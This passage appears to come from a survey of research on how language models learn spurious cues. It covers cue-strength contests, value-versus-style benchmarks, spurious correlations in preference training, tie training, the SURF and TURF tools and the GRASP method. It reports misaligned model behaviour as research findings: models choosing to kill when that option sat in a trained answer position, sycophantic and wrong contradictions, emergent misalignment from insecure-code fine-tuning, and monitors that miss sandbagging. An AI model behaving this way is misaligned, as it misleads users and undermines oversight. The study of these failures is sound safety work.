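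A habit of choosing one answer position could easily be mistaken for a change in values. Mishra and colleagues asked a Qwen 2.5 1.5B model trained to choose option A whether it would earn money by killing people or by honest work. It chose killing in 84% of samples when killing was option A, but never when killing was option B, so the training had taught it a position. After 200 further training steps on shuffled maths questions, it still chose killing as option A in 70% of samples.

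Mishra and colleagues tested only the two extremes, with the correct answer either always at A or shuffled. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) also compares two conditions, in models that learn to rate image quality. In training, an irrelevant cue, such as an arbitrary A or B identifier, was either correlated with people's ratings or independent of them. Training with the correlated cue improved agreement with people's ratings when the cue kept its meaning and reduced it when the meaning was reversed. The initial model was already sensitive to cues, and training with the independent cue largely removed this sensitivity.

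*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) varied how often a cue in the prompt accompanied the use of a search tool during training. Models later searched unnecessarily on maths tasks if at least 80% of the training examples with the cue had involved the search tool, but the effect largely disappeared at 70% and below. In Lovering and colleagues' design, 80% and 70% correspond to about 11% and 18% of all examples being spurious-only. However, the cue predicts which tool to use rather than distinguishing between two goals. No language-model study from 2026 appears to have varied the share of goal-distinguishing episodes as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did in mazes, so there is no comparable curve for the goals of language models.

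## Contests between 37 text cues, and values set against writing style

When a training set has no examples that distinguish between the cues, every cue fits it equally well. Frequency and reliability then can't determine which one the model will follow, so its choice shows a preference it already had. Warstadt and colleagues measured such preferences for 20 pairs of grammar cues. In August 2026, the feature-strength study mentioned in the section on grammar cues measured them for 663 pairs of cues in ordinary text. Its cues include lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim). The researchers did part of the work with an automated research scaffold from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

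### One score for each cue

In one contest, every training passage was either Spanish text with code, labelled X, or English prose, labelled Y. The researchers fine-tuned a model to answer with the right letter, then tested it on Spanish prose and English text with code. The model chose the letter based on language, so a developer who wanted it to detect code would have trained it to detect Spanish instead.

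Each of the 37 cues has two opposite values, such as Spanish or English, confident or hedged, false or accurate. Some cues are mechanical, such as a random string inserted once, or leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits throughout. The cues form 666 pairs, and the researchers could build passages for 663 of them. They ran each pair both ways round, which made 1,326 contests, mainly on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each one had the intended values. Both classes drew on the same topics, so the topic did not predict the label.

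The result of a contest between cues A and B is

*D*(A, B) = ½(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the average log-odds that the model gives to A's label over B's in the two kinds of conflicting passage. The unit is the nat, and 5 nats correspond to odds of about 148 to 1. Averaging the two kinds of passage cancels any general leaning towards the letter X, because A's label is X in one kind and Y in the other.

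The researchers then give each cue a *strength s*, chosen by least squares so that

*D*(A, B) ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

Cue strengths work like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. If three cues had strengths of 9, 4 and 1, the strongest should beat the others by 5 and 8 nats. Only the differences matter, since adding the same number to every strength doesn't change any prediction.

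### How well the scores predict

To test the scores, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the other pairs and predicted the missing result. They did this for fine-tuned models and for probes, which were linear classifiers trained on the original model's activations, averaged over the passage.

| | Fine-tuning | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained in left-out pairs (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
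| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

If the winners were random, the figure in the last row would be 50%. So 37 numbers account for most of the results in 663 pairs, at least when neither cue has a statistical advantage.

This is a forecast for a new pairing of familiar cues, since each cue in a left-out pair still appears in about 35 other pairs. A new cue would need some contests of its own before it had a score. Strength also summarises what models did without explaining it, whereas Lovering and colleagues tried to predict the winner from description lengths measured mostly on one cue at a time.

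The ranking carried over to other models better than the results for grammar cues might suggest. On 100 pairs, the ranks in four other models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, correlated with the original ones at 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning and 0.98 to 0.99 for probes. A realistic chat format produced the same winner in 91 of 100 pairs. The approach partly failed when six cues competed at once, which is closer to real data.

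Close contests are also hard to interpret. In about 40% of fine-tuning runs on nearly tied cues, the model gave the same letter for almost every passage, so it used neither cue. The averaging in *D* gives such a run a score close to zero however strong the cues are, so some apparent ties may be failed training runs. Retraining on the same data also sometimes changed the winner, much as McCoy and colleagues found with their 100 BERT models.

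### Why probes follow the cue that moves activations most

For probes, a short calculation in the study explains most of the ranking. Suppose that a passage's average activations are a common baseline plus ½**a** or −½**a**, depending on the value of cue A, and plus ½**b** or −½**b**, depending on cue B. In training the two cues always agree, so the average activations of the two classes differ by **a** + **b**, and a strongly regularised probe points roughly in that direction. On a passage with A's first value and B's second, the probe's score relative to the baseline is

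½(**a** − **b**)·(**a** + **b**) = ½(|**a**|² − |**b**|²)

The probe relies on whichever cue moves the activations further, and a cue's strength is proportional to the square of that distance. The distance is squared for much the same reason as in the earlier first-step formula for inputs of different sizes. The measured strengths fit this account well, even for odd cues such as leetspeak and the random string.

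Fine-tuning is less predictable. Cue strength in fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.63 with how far a cue moves the averaged activations, and 0.85 with how far it moves them at the final token, where the model is about to answer. Mechanical marks were much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on activations would suggest. The researchers could not establish why, but they suspect that a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to a single mark that barely changes the average over a whole passage.

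### The weakness of lying, sycophancy and harm

Leetspeak and language were among the strongest cues, while lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and referring to oneself as an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for classifiers trained to monitor models. The researchers give the example of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. If the positive examples all come from a special pipeline, the classifier may learn to recognise the pipeline's output and miss real sandbagging.

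Making the lies more blatant had only a small effect. In a contest between emotional tone and lying, the researchers tested the model on a flat, factual-sounding passage about ocean tides in which every sentence was absurdly false. The model still classified the passage by its lack of emotion, by a margin of 5.6 nats. Across 380 pairs, intensifying the losing cue moved fine-tuned models towards it by an average of 3.7 nats. That was enough to change the winner in 58% of near ties, but decisive contests had margins of 10 to 30 nats. Probes moved by only 0.22 nats.

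A cue may be weak because the model can detect it but relies on it little, or because the model can hardly detect it. For example, a model with 1.7 billion parameters may not have learned enough to detect that a passage is false. Warstadt and colleagues' control tasks separated these possibilities, but the contests alone can't. Ability to detect the cues seems to be part of the explanation, because in fine-tuning all the safety-related cues were stronger in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, harmfulness most clearly. That model is also from a newer generation, so size may not be the only reason.

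The preferences also affected how models learned to behave. In an earlier version of the study with 21 cues, the researchers taught a model to behave differently on the two classes of passage, for example to be truthful after one kind and to lie after the other. On well-separated pairs, the cue that won in classification always won here too, and the model's behaviour followed it about 90% of the time. The figure was about 92% for refusing requests and 80% for expressing caution. So a model can learn to tie a trait that matters for safety to an irrelevant property of the text.

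### Naming the intended cue

If data can't decide between two cues, an instruction might. The researchers added a sentence to the training prompt that named one cue, described its two values and told the model to ignore everything else. They compared the result with a neutral prompt of the same shape. (Inoculation prompting, which a later section covers, instead names an unwanted behaviour during training in order to suppress it elsewhere.)

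Naming a cue moved fine-tuned models towards it in the large majority of the 1,326 combinations of a pair and a named cue. This usually held when the named cue had been losing, which is the case that matters to a developer. Models moved away from some of the strongest cues when those cues were named, perhaps because there was little room to move further towards them. In Qwen3.6-27B, naming worked even for lying.

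Naming a cue in the instruction had little effect on probes. The instruction came before the passage, so it could have changed how the model represented the passage, but the passage's activations barely changed. Naming a cue seems to change which property the model uses for its answer, not how it represents the passage. A developer who can't remove a correlation from the data may therefore have more control over a fine-tuned classifier than over a probe.

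### When reversing the correlation changes the winner

For some pairs of cues, the one the fine-tuned model learned depended on the direction of the correlation between them, which a single score per cue can't account for. The model learned mood when happy passages were confident and sad ones hedged, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. Reversing the correlation also changed the winner between sycophancy and hedging, between sycophancy and remarks in parentheses, and between arguing for a thesis and one of the inserted strings.

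This happened almost only in fine-tuning. The calculation for probes suggests why they are mostly unaffected. When the correlation is reversed, the classes differ by **a** − **b** and the conflicting passages by **a** + **b**, but the product of the two is the same as before. Affected pairs usually had correlated activations. Other correlated pairs showed no large difference, and the researchers found no rule that predicts these exceptions. Perhaps "confident and happy" is a natural category for the model, so the training set contains a third cue besides the two intended ones.

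The researchers rate this work slightly below a mid-programme update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They checked the experimental designs and spot-checked the headline numbers but did not review the code in detail. They think at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, and give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about the pipeline that generated the passages. If "lying" passages differ from accurate ones in some unplanned way, the contest is not between the cues named in the labels. The general pattern deserves more trust than the rank of any one cue, because it recurred across models and training methods.

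### Preferences without any training

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 with prompts containing 16 labelled examples that fitted two cues equally well. In one prompt, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. The label the model then gives a positive restaurant review shows whether it relies on sentiment or topic.

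The original GPT-3 and a version further trained to follow instructions both strongly preferred sentiment to topic, length, punctuation and particular words, so models do not always favor surface cues over cues that depend on meaning. On sentence pairs from MNLI where word overlap and entailment pointed to different answers, the original followed overlap in 69.5% of cases, compared with 39.2% for the instruction-trained version.

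Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less standard cue of each pair, such as length instead of sentiment. The table shows how often the models followed that cue in conflicts, averaged over all tasks.

| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
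| An instruction that names the cue | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples replaced with distinguishing ones | 65.5% | 51.6% |

In the last row, 8 of the 16 examples distinguish the two cues. The intended cue is therefore right every time and its rival only half the time, so the rival carries no information about the label. A learner that relied on these statistics would ignore it. The instruction-tuned model followed the intended cue in barely half of the conflicts, and naming the cue had a slightly larger effect than this evidence. Sixteen examples are few, and some of these cues, such as word overlap, are hard for a model to identify from a prompt. Even so, GPT-3's prior preference clearly outweighed much of the evidence in the examples.

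### Values paired with styles

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models infer a person's values or more superficial preferences from examples in the prompt. Each prompt shows a user choosing repeatedly between two AI assistants. In one set, the user always chooses a legal assistant that avoids harm and sends frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and sends few. The final question swaps the update frequencies, and the model has to predict whether the user will choose an assistant that avoids harm but sends few updates or one that corrects past errors and sends many.

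The benchmark sets 11 values against 20 "shallow preferences". Six of the values are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and justice, and five come from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as tradition and security. Some of the preferences concern writing style, such as formal or informal address, and others concern how an assistant behaves, such as how often it gives feedback. Ashkinaze and colleagues combined the values and preferences into 400 sets of choices in areas such as health care and finance. Using three different numbers of examples and ten test questions per set, they produced 12,000 prompts.

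They ran three checks with people:

- Raters who knew the definitions could tell values from shallow preferences. For the 20 preferences in the final benchmark and the values together, they were right 91% of the time, leaving out undecided ratings.
- People who knew which value a user preferred expected the user to choose the matching assistant in 91% of 200 trials.
- People who knew the two combinations of value and preference matched them to the right assistants in 98% of 210 trials.

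The models followed the value in only 30% of the re-paired questions. All nine were below 50%, from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models generally did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. The newest model dates from April 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

Results varied more between values than between areas of life. Models followed tradition in 51% of cases and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) in 42%. They tended to follow values that they rated as distinctive and uncommon. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that representing values distinctly in training might therefore help more than representing them more often. This is speculative, because a model's estimate of how many people hold a value doesn't measure how often that value occurs in its training data.

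The models could recognise the values. When told which value the user preferred, they chose the matching assistant 95% of the time, and when told the two combinations, they matched them correctly 99% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer on their own which value lies behind a series of choices. But these checks used the original pairings, in which no known user preference conflicted with the value, so they don't show whether the models would put a value above a conflicting style.

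### Is following the style a mistake?

The prompts contain no right answer, so a score of 30% does not mean the models failed. "This user wants to avoid harm" and "this user wants frequent updates" predict every example choice equally well. Under Bayes' rule, such evidence leaves the odds between two hypotheses unchanged, so even an ideal reasoner would rely on its prior beliefs about users. This also explains why adding examples made no difference, with a rate of 31% for the fewest examples and 30% for 20 or 40. If the models had followed style only because it was easier to read in each example, more examples should have strengthened the evidence for style and lowered the rate.

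The models' prior may be sensible. Someone who has chosen the assistant with frequent updates 40 times might well want those updates, since they affect the user every day and the difference in values may seldom matter. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. None of their checks gave people the main test, so we don't know whether people would score above 30% either.

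Their stronger evidence comes from a version in which following the style is clearly a mistake, because they told the models to base their predictions on the user's underlying values and to defer to those values in any conflict. The average rose only to 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step, without this instruction, lowered it to 25%, and the written reasons often mentioned the shallow preference. The instruction didn't specify which value to follow, so the models still had to work that out from the choices. In the contests between text cues, the prompt named the exact cue and helped much more.

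The benchmark measures learning from examples in the prompt, so it doesn't measure what a model would learn from fine-tuning on such choices. In the feature-strength study, the two methods produced only moderately similar rankings of cues (0.63, over 32 pairs), and the margins were about a sixth as large with examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning. A model that favours style after reading 40 choices might favour it more after fine-tuning on thousands, or might learn to separate style from values.

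### A proposal for adding distinguishing examples

Neither study's main experiment varies frequency or reliability. In the text contests, both cues appear in every training passage and are always right. The Deep Value Benchmark changes the number of example choices but never their consistency. The results therefore show a model's starting preference but not how much evidence would overturn it.

In a side experiment, the feature-strength researchers added counterexamples and found that their number mattered rather than their fraction, for both fine-tuning and probes. This further supports the view that absolute numbers matter most when a model has spare capacity. They also tried adding one whole cell of conflicting passages, labelled by the weaker cue, and testing on the other conflicting cell. This moved nearly every pair towards the weaker cue by 10 to 20 nats and was enough in 69% of cases.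 It failed systematically when the gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats, mostly for behaviours such as lying.

These results suggest a way to combine strength with a sweep of distinguishing examples. What follows is a proposal, not a finding. Suppose that *n* distinguishing examples shift the contest towards the target cue by *g*(*n*) nats. The predicted result is then

*D*(*n*) = *s*(target) − *s*(spurious) + *g*(*n*)

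and the model should switch to the target cue when *g*(*n*) equals the gap in strength. If a sweep on other pairs had given shifts of 5 nats for 30 examples and 9 nats for 100 (invented numbers), a pair with a gap of 7 nats should switch somewhere between 30 and 100. The formula also gives a rough account of the failures above 12.7 nats, as cases where the gap was larger than the shift that a whole cell could produce.

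The same *g*(*n*) probably won't work for every pair. When the spurious cue was leetspeak, even a whole cell of conflicting passages hardly changed the model's behaviour, so the shift may need its own scale for each spurious cue. A fair test would fit the scale on a few values of *n* and predict the switch at others, with several runs at each value and both directions of the correlation. Frequency should be varied separately, by adding passages that have neither value of a cue, such as text that is neither confident nor hedged. The experimenter would have to check what effect these extra passages have by themselves. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clean examples in *Homeopathic Learning* strengthened a behaviour only when they lacked a trigger that marked the other examples.

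To apply the same design to values, an experimenter could fine-tune a model on the benchmark's choices, add between zero and a few hundred re-paired choices in which the user sticks to the value, and test on values and styles from other sets. If a few dozen re-paired choices were enough, the 30% would reflect a weak prior that ordinary data could correct. If hundreds made little difference, values would resemble lying in the text contests, where even a whole cell of conflicting passages was often not enough.

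## Accidental correlations in preference and post-training data

The data used to turn a language model into a chat assistant contain many correlations that nobody planned, whereas most of the studies in the last few sections created theirs on purpose. People who compare two answers may often choose the longer one because it is also more complete, and a model trained on their choices may then learn to write longer answers. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* gives wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as examples of such shortcuts.

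*Preference training* uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. In one version, developers first train a *reward model* that gives each answer a score. If the better answer scores *r*₁ and the other *r*₂, the reward model predicts the label with probability σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), and training raises this probability. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers with high scores. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. It applies the same formula to a score that depends on how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

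score = β ln(probability under the model / probability under the starting model)

The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to where it started.

### Why labels based on quality may not be enough

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, ask what happens when people's choices depend only on the target cue and the amount of data is unlimited. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

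- An answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed properties, and training changes only the weights.
- Changing a spurious property, with the target properties held fixed, never changes people's preferences.
- The differences in score within pairs stay small, so that σ is close to a straight line.
- No property is an exact combination of the others.

Training then amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers in each pair. Take one target property, quality, and one spurious property, length. Let *c* and *s* be the preferred answer's lead in quality and in length, and let E stand for an average over all pairs. The weight that training adds to length is

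(2/β) × (E[*c*²]E[*s*] − E[*cs*]E[*c*]) / (E[*c*²]E[*s*²] − E[*cs*]²)

The first term in the numerator comes from the average difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, and the second comes from the correlation between length and quality. If either E[*s*] or E[*cs*] is nonzero, the weight on length is "generically" nonzero, meaning it is zero only if the two terms cancel exactly. Moya and colleagues prove this for any number of properties and show that training a reward model is a special case of the same calculation.

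Suppose the better answer leads by one or two units of quality, equally often. It is one unit longer in 90% of pairs and one unit shorter in the rest, whatever the quality gap. People choose the better answer 60% of the time, and their mistakes have nothing to do with length. Then E[*c*] = 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 and E[*s*] = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while E[*c*²] = 2.5, E[*s*²] = 1 and E[*cs*] = 1.2. In units of 2/β, the weight on length is

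(2.5 × 0.16 − 1.2 × 0.3) / (2.5 × 1 − 1.2²) = 0.04/1.06 ≈ 0.038

and the weight on quality is about 0.102. The model would therefore prefer an answer that is three units longer to one that is one unit better. Early in training its reliance on length is even greater, because the first step changes the weights in proportion to E[*c*] and E[*s*], or 0.3 and 0.16.

### When the two terms cancel

Exact cancellation happens in a standard case, the Bradley–Terry model of paired choices. In this model, people choose the better answer with probability σ(*kc*), where *c* is the quality gap, so they make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger. Logistic regression on unlimited data then recovers *k* as the effect of quality and gives length no weight, however strongly length and quality correlate.

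Length gained weight in the example because people were right 60% of the time whether the gap in quality was one unit or two. A model that used only quality would give probabilities too close to 50% for the close pairs. Length usually favors the same answer as quality, so adding some weight to it improves the predictions. The outcome can change again if we don't assume that score differences are small. If people always chose the better answer in this example, the weight on quality would keep growing and eventually become much larger than the weight on length, as in the earlier linear model with a target cue that is never wrong.

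So a model trained on labels that depend only on quality may still use length, but it won't necessarily use every property that correlates with quality. Earlier sections gave reasons why it might use such a property, including a penalty on large weights and stopping training early. It might also do so because it detects the target only imprecisely. Moya and colleagues also trained small nonlinear networks on data in which a shortcut indicated quality much more precisely than the intended properties did. When they reversed the shortcut's correlation with quality in the test, accuracy was about 25%, and it stayed low as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

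Selecting pairs so that preferred and rejected answers are equally long on average removes the first term of the formula but not the second. In the example, the weight on length would then become negative, and the model would favour short answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which cancels the average difference in style between preferred and rejected answers, acknowledges that doing so leaves the effect of the correlation in place.

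### Choosing hotels

Moya and colleagues tested a language model on a task with known spurious cues. They used DPO to train Llama 3.2 1B on 5,000 pairs of hotel descriptions, each with a traveller's needs and a label for the better hotel. The label depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other attributes, including the size of the lobby, the age of the building and the number of employees, did not affect the label but had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's true value. In the tests, they kept, removed or reversed this correlation.

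| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties that differ strongly in the spurious attributes | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With ties whose spurious attributes still follow true value | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

After ordinary training, Llama's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points when the correlation was reversed. A model that followed only the spurious attributes would have scored close to zero on that test, so Llama was still relying mainly on the right ones.

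### Tie training

The other two rows of the table show Moya and colleagues' proposed remedy. A *tie* is a pair of equally good answers that differ in a spurious property. The developer adds ties to the training set, picks the "better" answer in each at random, and leaves the training method unchanged. In the first section's terms, ties are examples with only the spurious cue, and the label follows that cue half of the time. Adding them therefore makes the spurious cue less reliable without changing how reliable the target cue is.

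In the quality and length example, suppose ties make up 30% of the training set. The table gives the resulting weights in units of 2/β.

| Training data | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.102 | 0.038 |
| 30% ties, one answer longer by one unit | 0.111 | 0.019 |
| 30% ties, one answer longer by three units | 0.118 | 0.004 |
| A model that cannot detect length | 0.120 | 0 |

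Ties whose answers differ in length by one unit halve the weight on length, and ties with a three-unit difference cut it by about 90%. The weight on quality rises towards the value it would have if the model could not use length. The weight on length falls because any nonzero value makes the model favour one answer in each tie. Half of the labels then go against the model, and a wrong prediction raises the logistic loss more than an equally confident right one lowers it.

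The hotel results fit this account. Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, but ties with a strong spurious contrast helped much more when the correlation was reversed. In a separate sweep with five runs at each share, accuracy on reversed pairs rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when ties made up half of the set. About half of this gain came from the first 10% of ties. The sweep is one of the few to show how a language model's reliance changes with the share of corrective examples, although the task is artificial and the model is small.

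Tie training has two limits. First, someone has to judge that two answers are equally good without being swayed by the spurious property, which is easy for invented hotels but hard for persuasive essays. Moya and colleagues found that near-ties also work, and they name the automatic construction of ties as an open problem. Second, the weights in their analysis of DPO represent changes from the starting model. Ties reduce the reliance that preference training adds, but if the starting model already favoured long answers, they do not remove that preference.

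### Choosing ties under a budget

Ties cost computation, and some of them have no effect. In a follow-up from October 2026, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, work out which ones to add. If *m* is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers and **d** is their difference in spurious properties, training on the tie in both directions pushes the weights against

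(β/2) tanh(*m*/2) **d**

If the model already scores both answers equally, *m* is zero and the tie changes nothing. To find a tie's full effect, the researchers also calculate how the other weights change and whether the tie reduces reliance overall. They prove that choosing the ties with the largest predicted reductions is the best use of a fixed budget, as long as the total weight of the added ties is small.

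That calculation takes a lot of compute for a language model, so they propose choosing the ties with the largest score differences, which require no gradients. If the spurious differences among the candidates follow a Gaussian distribution with the same shape as in the training data, the expected benefit of a tie with score difference *m* is proportional to *m* tanh(*m*/2). A tie with a score difference of 2 then has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a difference of 0.2. In linear models, neural networks and language models, targeted selection used fewer ties than random selection to reduce reliance by about the same amount.

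The rule could backfire if some of the candidates are not true ties. A model may score one answer much higher because it is better, and the rule would pick exactly those pairs. The researchers avoid most of this risk by changing only known spurious properties of an existing answer.

### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO

Models trained on such data with different methods could pick up different shortcuts. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the good answers, and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which uses answers labelled individually as good or bad. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. This produced 162 trained models.

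Some of the patterns were marks that appeared only in correct answers, such as an irrelevant date or the word "number". Others made the data too narrow, for example by keeping every correct arithmetic answer between 1 and 5. The tests used a wider range of questions.

| Task | Method with the highest accuracy | Effect of going from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | Supervised fine-tuning in most settings (about 40–48%, against 30–34% for DPO and KTO) | Large drop when the pattern was always answering "no answer" |
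| Grade-school maths | DPO and KTO | Little change or a slight rise in most cases |
| Instructions with constraints | No clear winner | A drop when correct answers could use only three words; very low accuracy throughout on the other two datasets |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is the most robust on every task. They suggest that imitating whole answers helps a model attend to the document, while comparing right and wrong solutions helps with arithmetic. But DPO and KTO were already ahead in maths at 10%, so their lead may only reflect that they suit the task better. Supervised fine-tuning was more accurate on documents, but its accuracy also fell more sharply there.

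The study measured accuracy on ordinary questions, not on questions where the spurious pattern conflicted with the right answer. A model can answer a maths problem correctly and still insert the word "number" because it learned to. The results therefore show how much the patterns hurt performance, but may understate reliance in the sense used here. The study also tested only two shares of training data with the pattern, so it can't show at what share a change begins.

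### Patterns from separately collected datasets

Developers of chat assistants combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models also learn incidental differences between these datasets. If the coding examples happen to have unusually formal prompts, formal language may become a cue for writing code. No single dataset looks wrong, because the correlation appears only in the combined data.

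Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF to find such behaviours. It needs only the model's answers and a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right:

1. It draws up to five properties from a large list, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "asks for a yes-or-no answer".
2. A language model writes a prompt with all of these properties, and the model under test answers it.
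3. Another language model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and draws their properties more often in the next round.

Each round typically has 360 prompts, and a search usually settles after 5 to 15 rounds. SURF found failures in every model tested, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2025. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Of the 75 final prompts from a search for such wrong contradictions, 52% produced one in Haiku and 9% in the larger Opus 4.5. SURF searches for prompts that cause failures, so these figures don't measure failure rates in everyday use. The failures usually recurred when the prompt was reworded.

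Tracing a failure to its source requires the training data, so Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI released with its full data. Their second tool, TURF, has a language model list ten properties of every training prompt and ten of every response. Given a failure, TURF finds the 1,000 training responses most similar to the faulty part of the answer. It then identifies which properties of the failing prompt are most common among the prompts paired with those responses.

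**Formal words and code.** Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code that nobody had asked for. TURF found elaborate vocabulary in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 most similar responses. The cue's reliability would be the share of formal prompts that have code-filled responses, which this figure doesn't measure. The count for "elucidate" comes closer. The word appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of these cases come from a single coding dataset.

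**Denying true inventions.** One dataset of about 11,000 prompts teaches Tülu 3 to question false premises. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correct the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to respond to the form of the question and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

Murray and colleagues tested the second explanation by training models on different mixes. Wrong denials became rarer when they removed examples with false inventions or added examples with true ones. The models still rejected more than 90% of false inventions. The examples with true inventions work as distinguishing examples, because the form of the question and the facts point to different responses. Removing the rest of the 11,000 prompts also lowered the general rate of denials, so the number of invention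 questions alone would not have been enough to predict how often the model makes this mistake.

Murray and colleagues tested a cue more directly by adding it to prompts. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths sets. In the same dataset, 65% of the responses use a Python algebra package that Tülu 3 can't run. When LaTeX was added to ordinary maths problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the package 50% more often, made up the package's output and got more answers wrong. Further training with rewards for correct maths answers did not remove this behaviour.

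A pattern can affect a model's behavior even if it is very rare in the training data. Only 220 of Tülu 3's 940,000 training prompts (0.02%) concern its own identity, but Tülu 3 sometimes generated statements that its developer had also made other companies' models. As with the rare triggers in the section on dataset size, the pattern's rarity did little to prevent this, perhaps because hardly any other examples contradicted the pattern.

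### Suppressing a spurious factor without labels

SURF needs a description of the failure, and building contrasting ties requires some idea of the spurious property. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan et al., 2026) proposes a method called GRASP that requires neither. The paper considers data in which a single factor, such as a malicious persona or a political slant, affects the examples regardless of their content. Each such example pushes the model's weights in the same direction, while the varied content pushes them in many different directions. The strongest common direction should therefore correspond to the spurious factor.

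GRASP works in three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model as usual, using a method (LoRA) that records the change to each weight matrix as a separate matrix Δ*W*.
2. Find the strongest direction in each Δ*W*. This is the matrix **uv**ᵀ, where **u** and **v** are the leading singular vectors of Δ*W*.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original, but remove the part of each gradient *G* that lies along this direction: *G* − ⟨*G*, **uv**ᵀ⟩**uv**ᵀ.

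The original model keeps whatever it already represented along that direction, and fine-tuning just can't add to it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the method finds the right direction if the spurious factor pushes harder than the task and the task is spread over many directions. With unlimited data, the match between the true and estimated directions (1 is perfect) is at least

1 − 2*R*/√*k*

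where *R* is the strength of the task's average push relative to the spurious one, and *k* is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the task pushes a fifth as hard and has 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9.

GRASP was tested on three datasets. Training on two of them, insecure code and bad medical advice, causes emergent misalignment, which the next section covers. The third consists of Reddit posts about personal finance. GPT-4o classified 70% of these posts as right-leaning and the rest as neutral.

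| Fine-tuning data | Side effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (32 billion parameters) | Misaligned answers to general questions | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice (1.5 billion) | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Finance posts (1.5 billion) | Right-leaning answers on other political topics | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

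The 4.0% figure for insecure code excludes incoherent answers. Including them raises it to 59.1%, and GRASP still brought that to zero. A variant that used labelled answers to find the direction did worse after two passes through the data, leaving 3.3% of answers misaligned. The medical result rests on small numbers, roughly 20 misaligned answers compared with 4, out of at most 800.

The finance result is mixed, despite the higher task score. Before any fine-tuning, the model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time and scored 1.69 for the substance of its financial advice. GRASP therefore prevented a little over half of the political drift, but the fine-tuned model still gave much worse advice than the original.

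GRASP also cannot determine whether the strongest direction is spurious. If the intended behaviour is uniform, such as always answering in French, the method could suppress it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction and using judgement. The method also depends on the factor being common. A slant in 70% of the posts can dominate the change in the weights, but the link between "elucidate" and code comes from about 2,000 examples among 940,000 and would be unlikely to be the strongest direction.

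## The share of harmful examples and emergent misalignment

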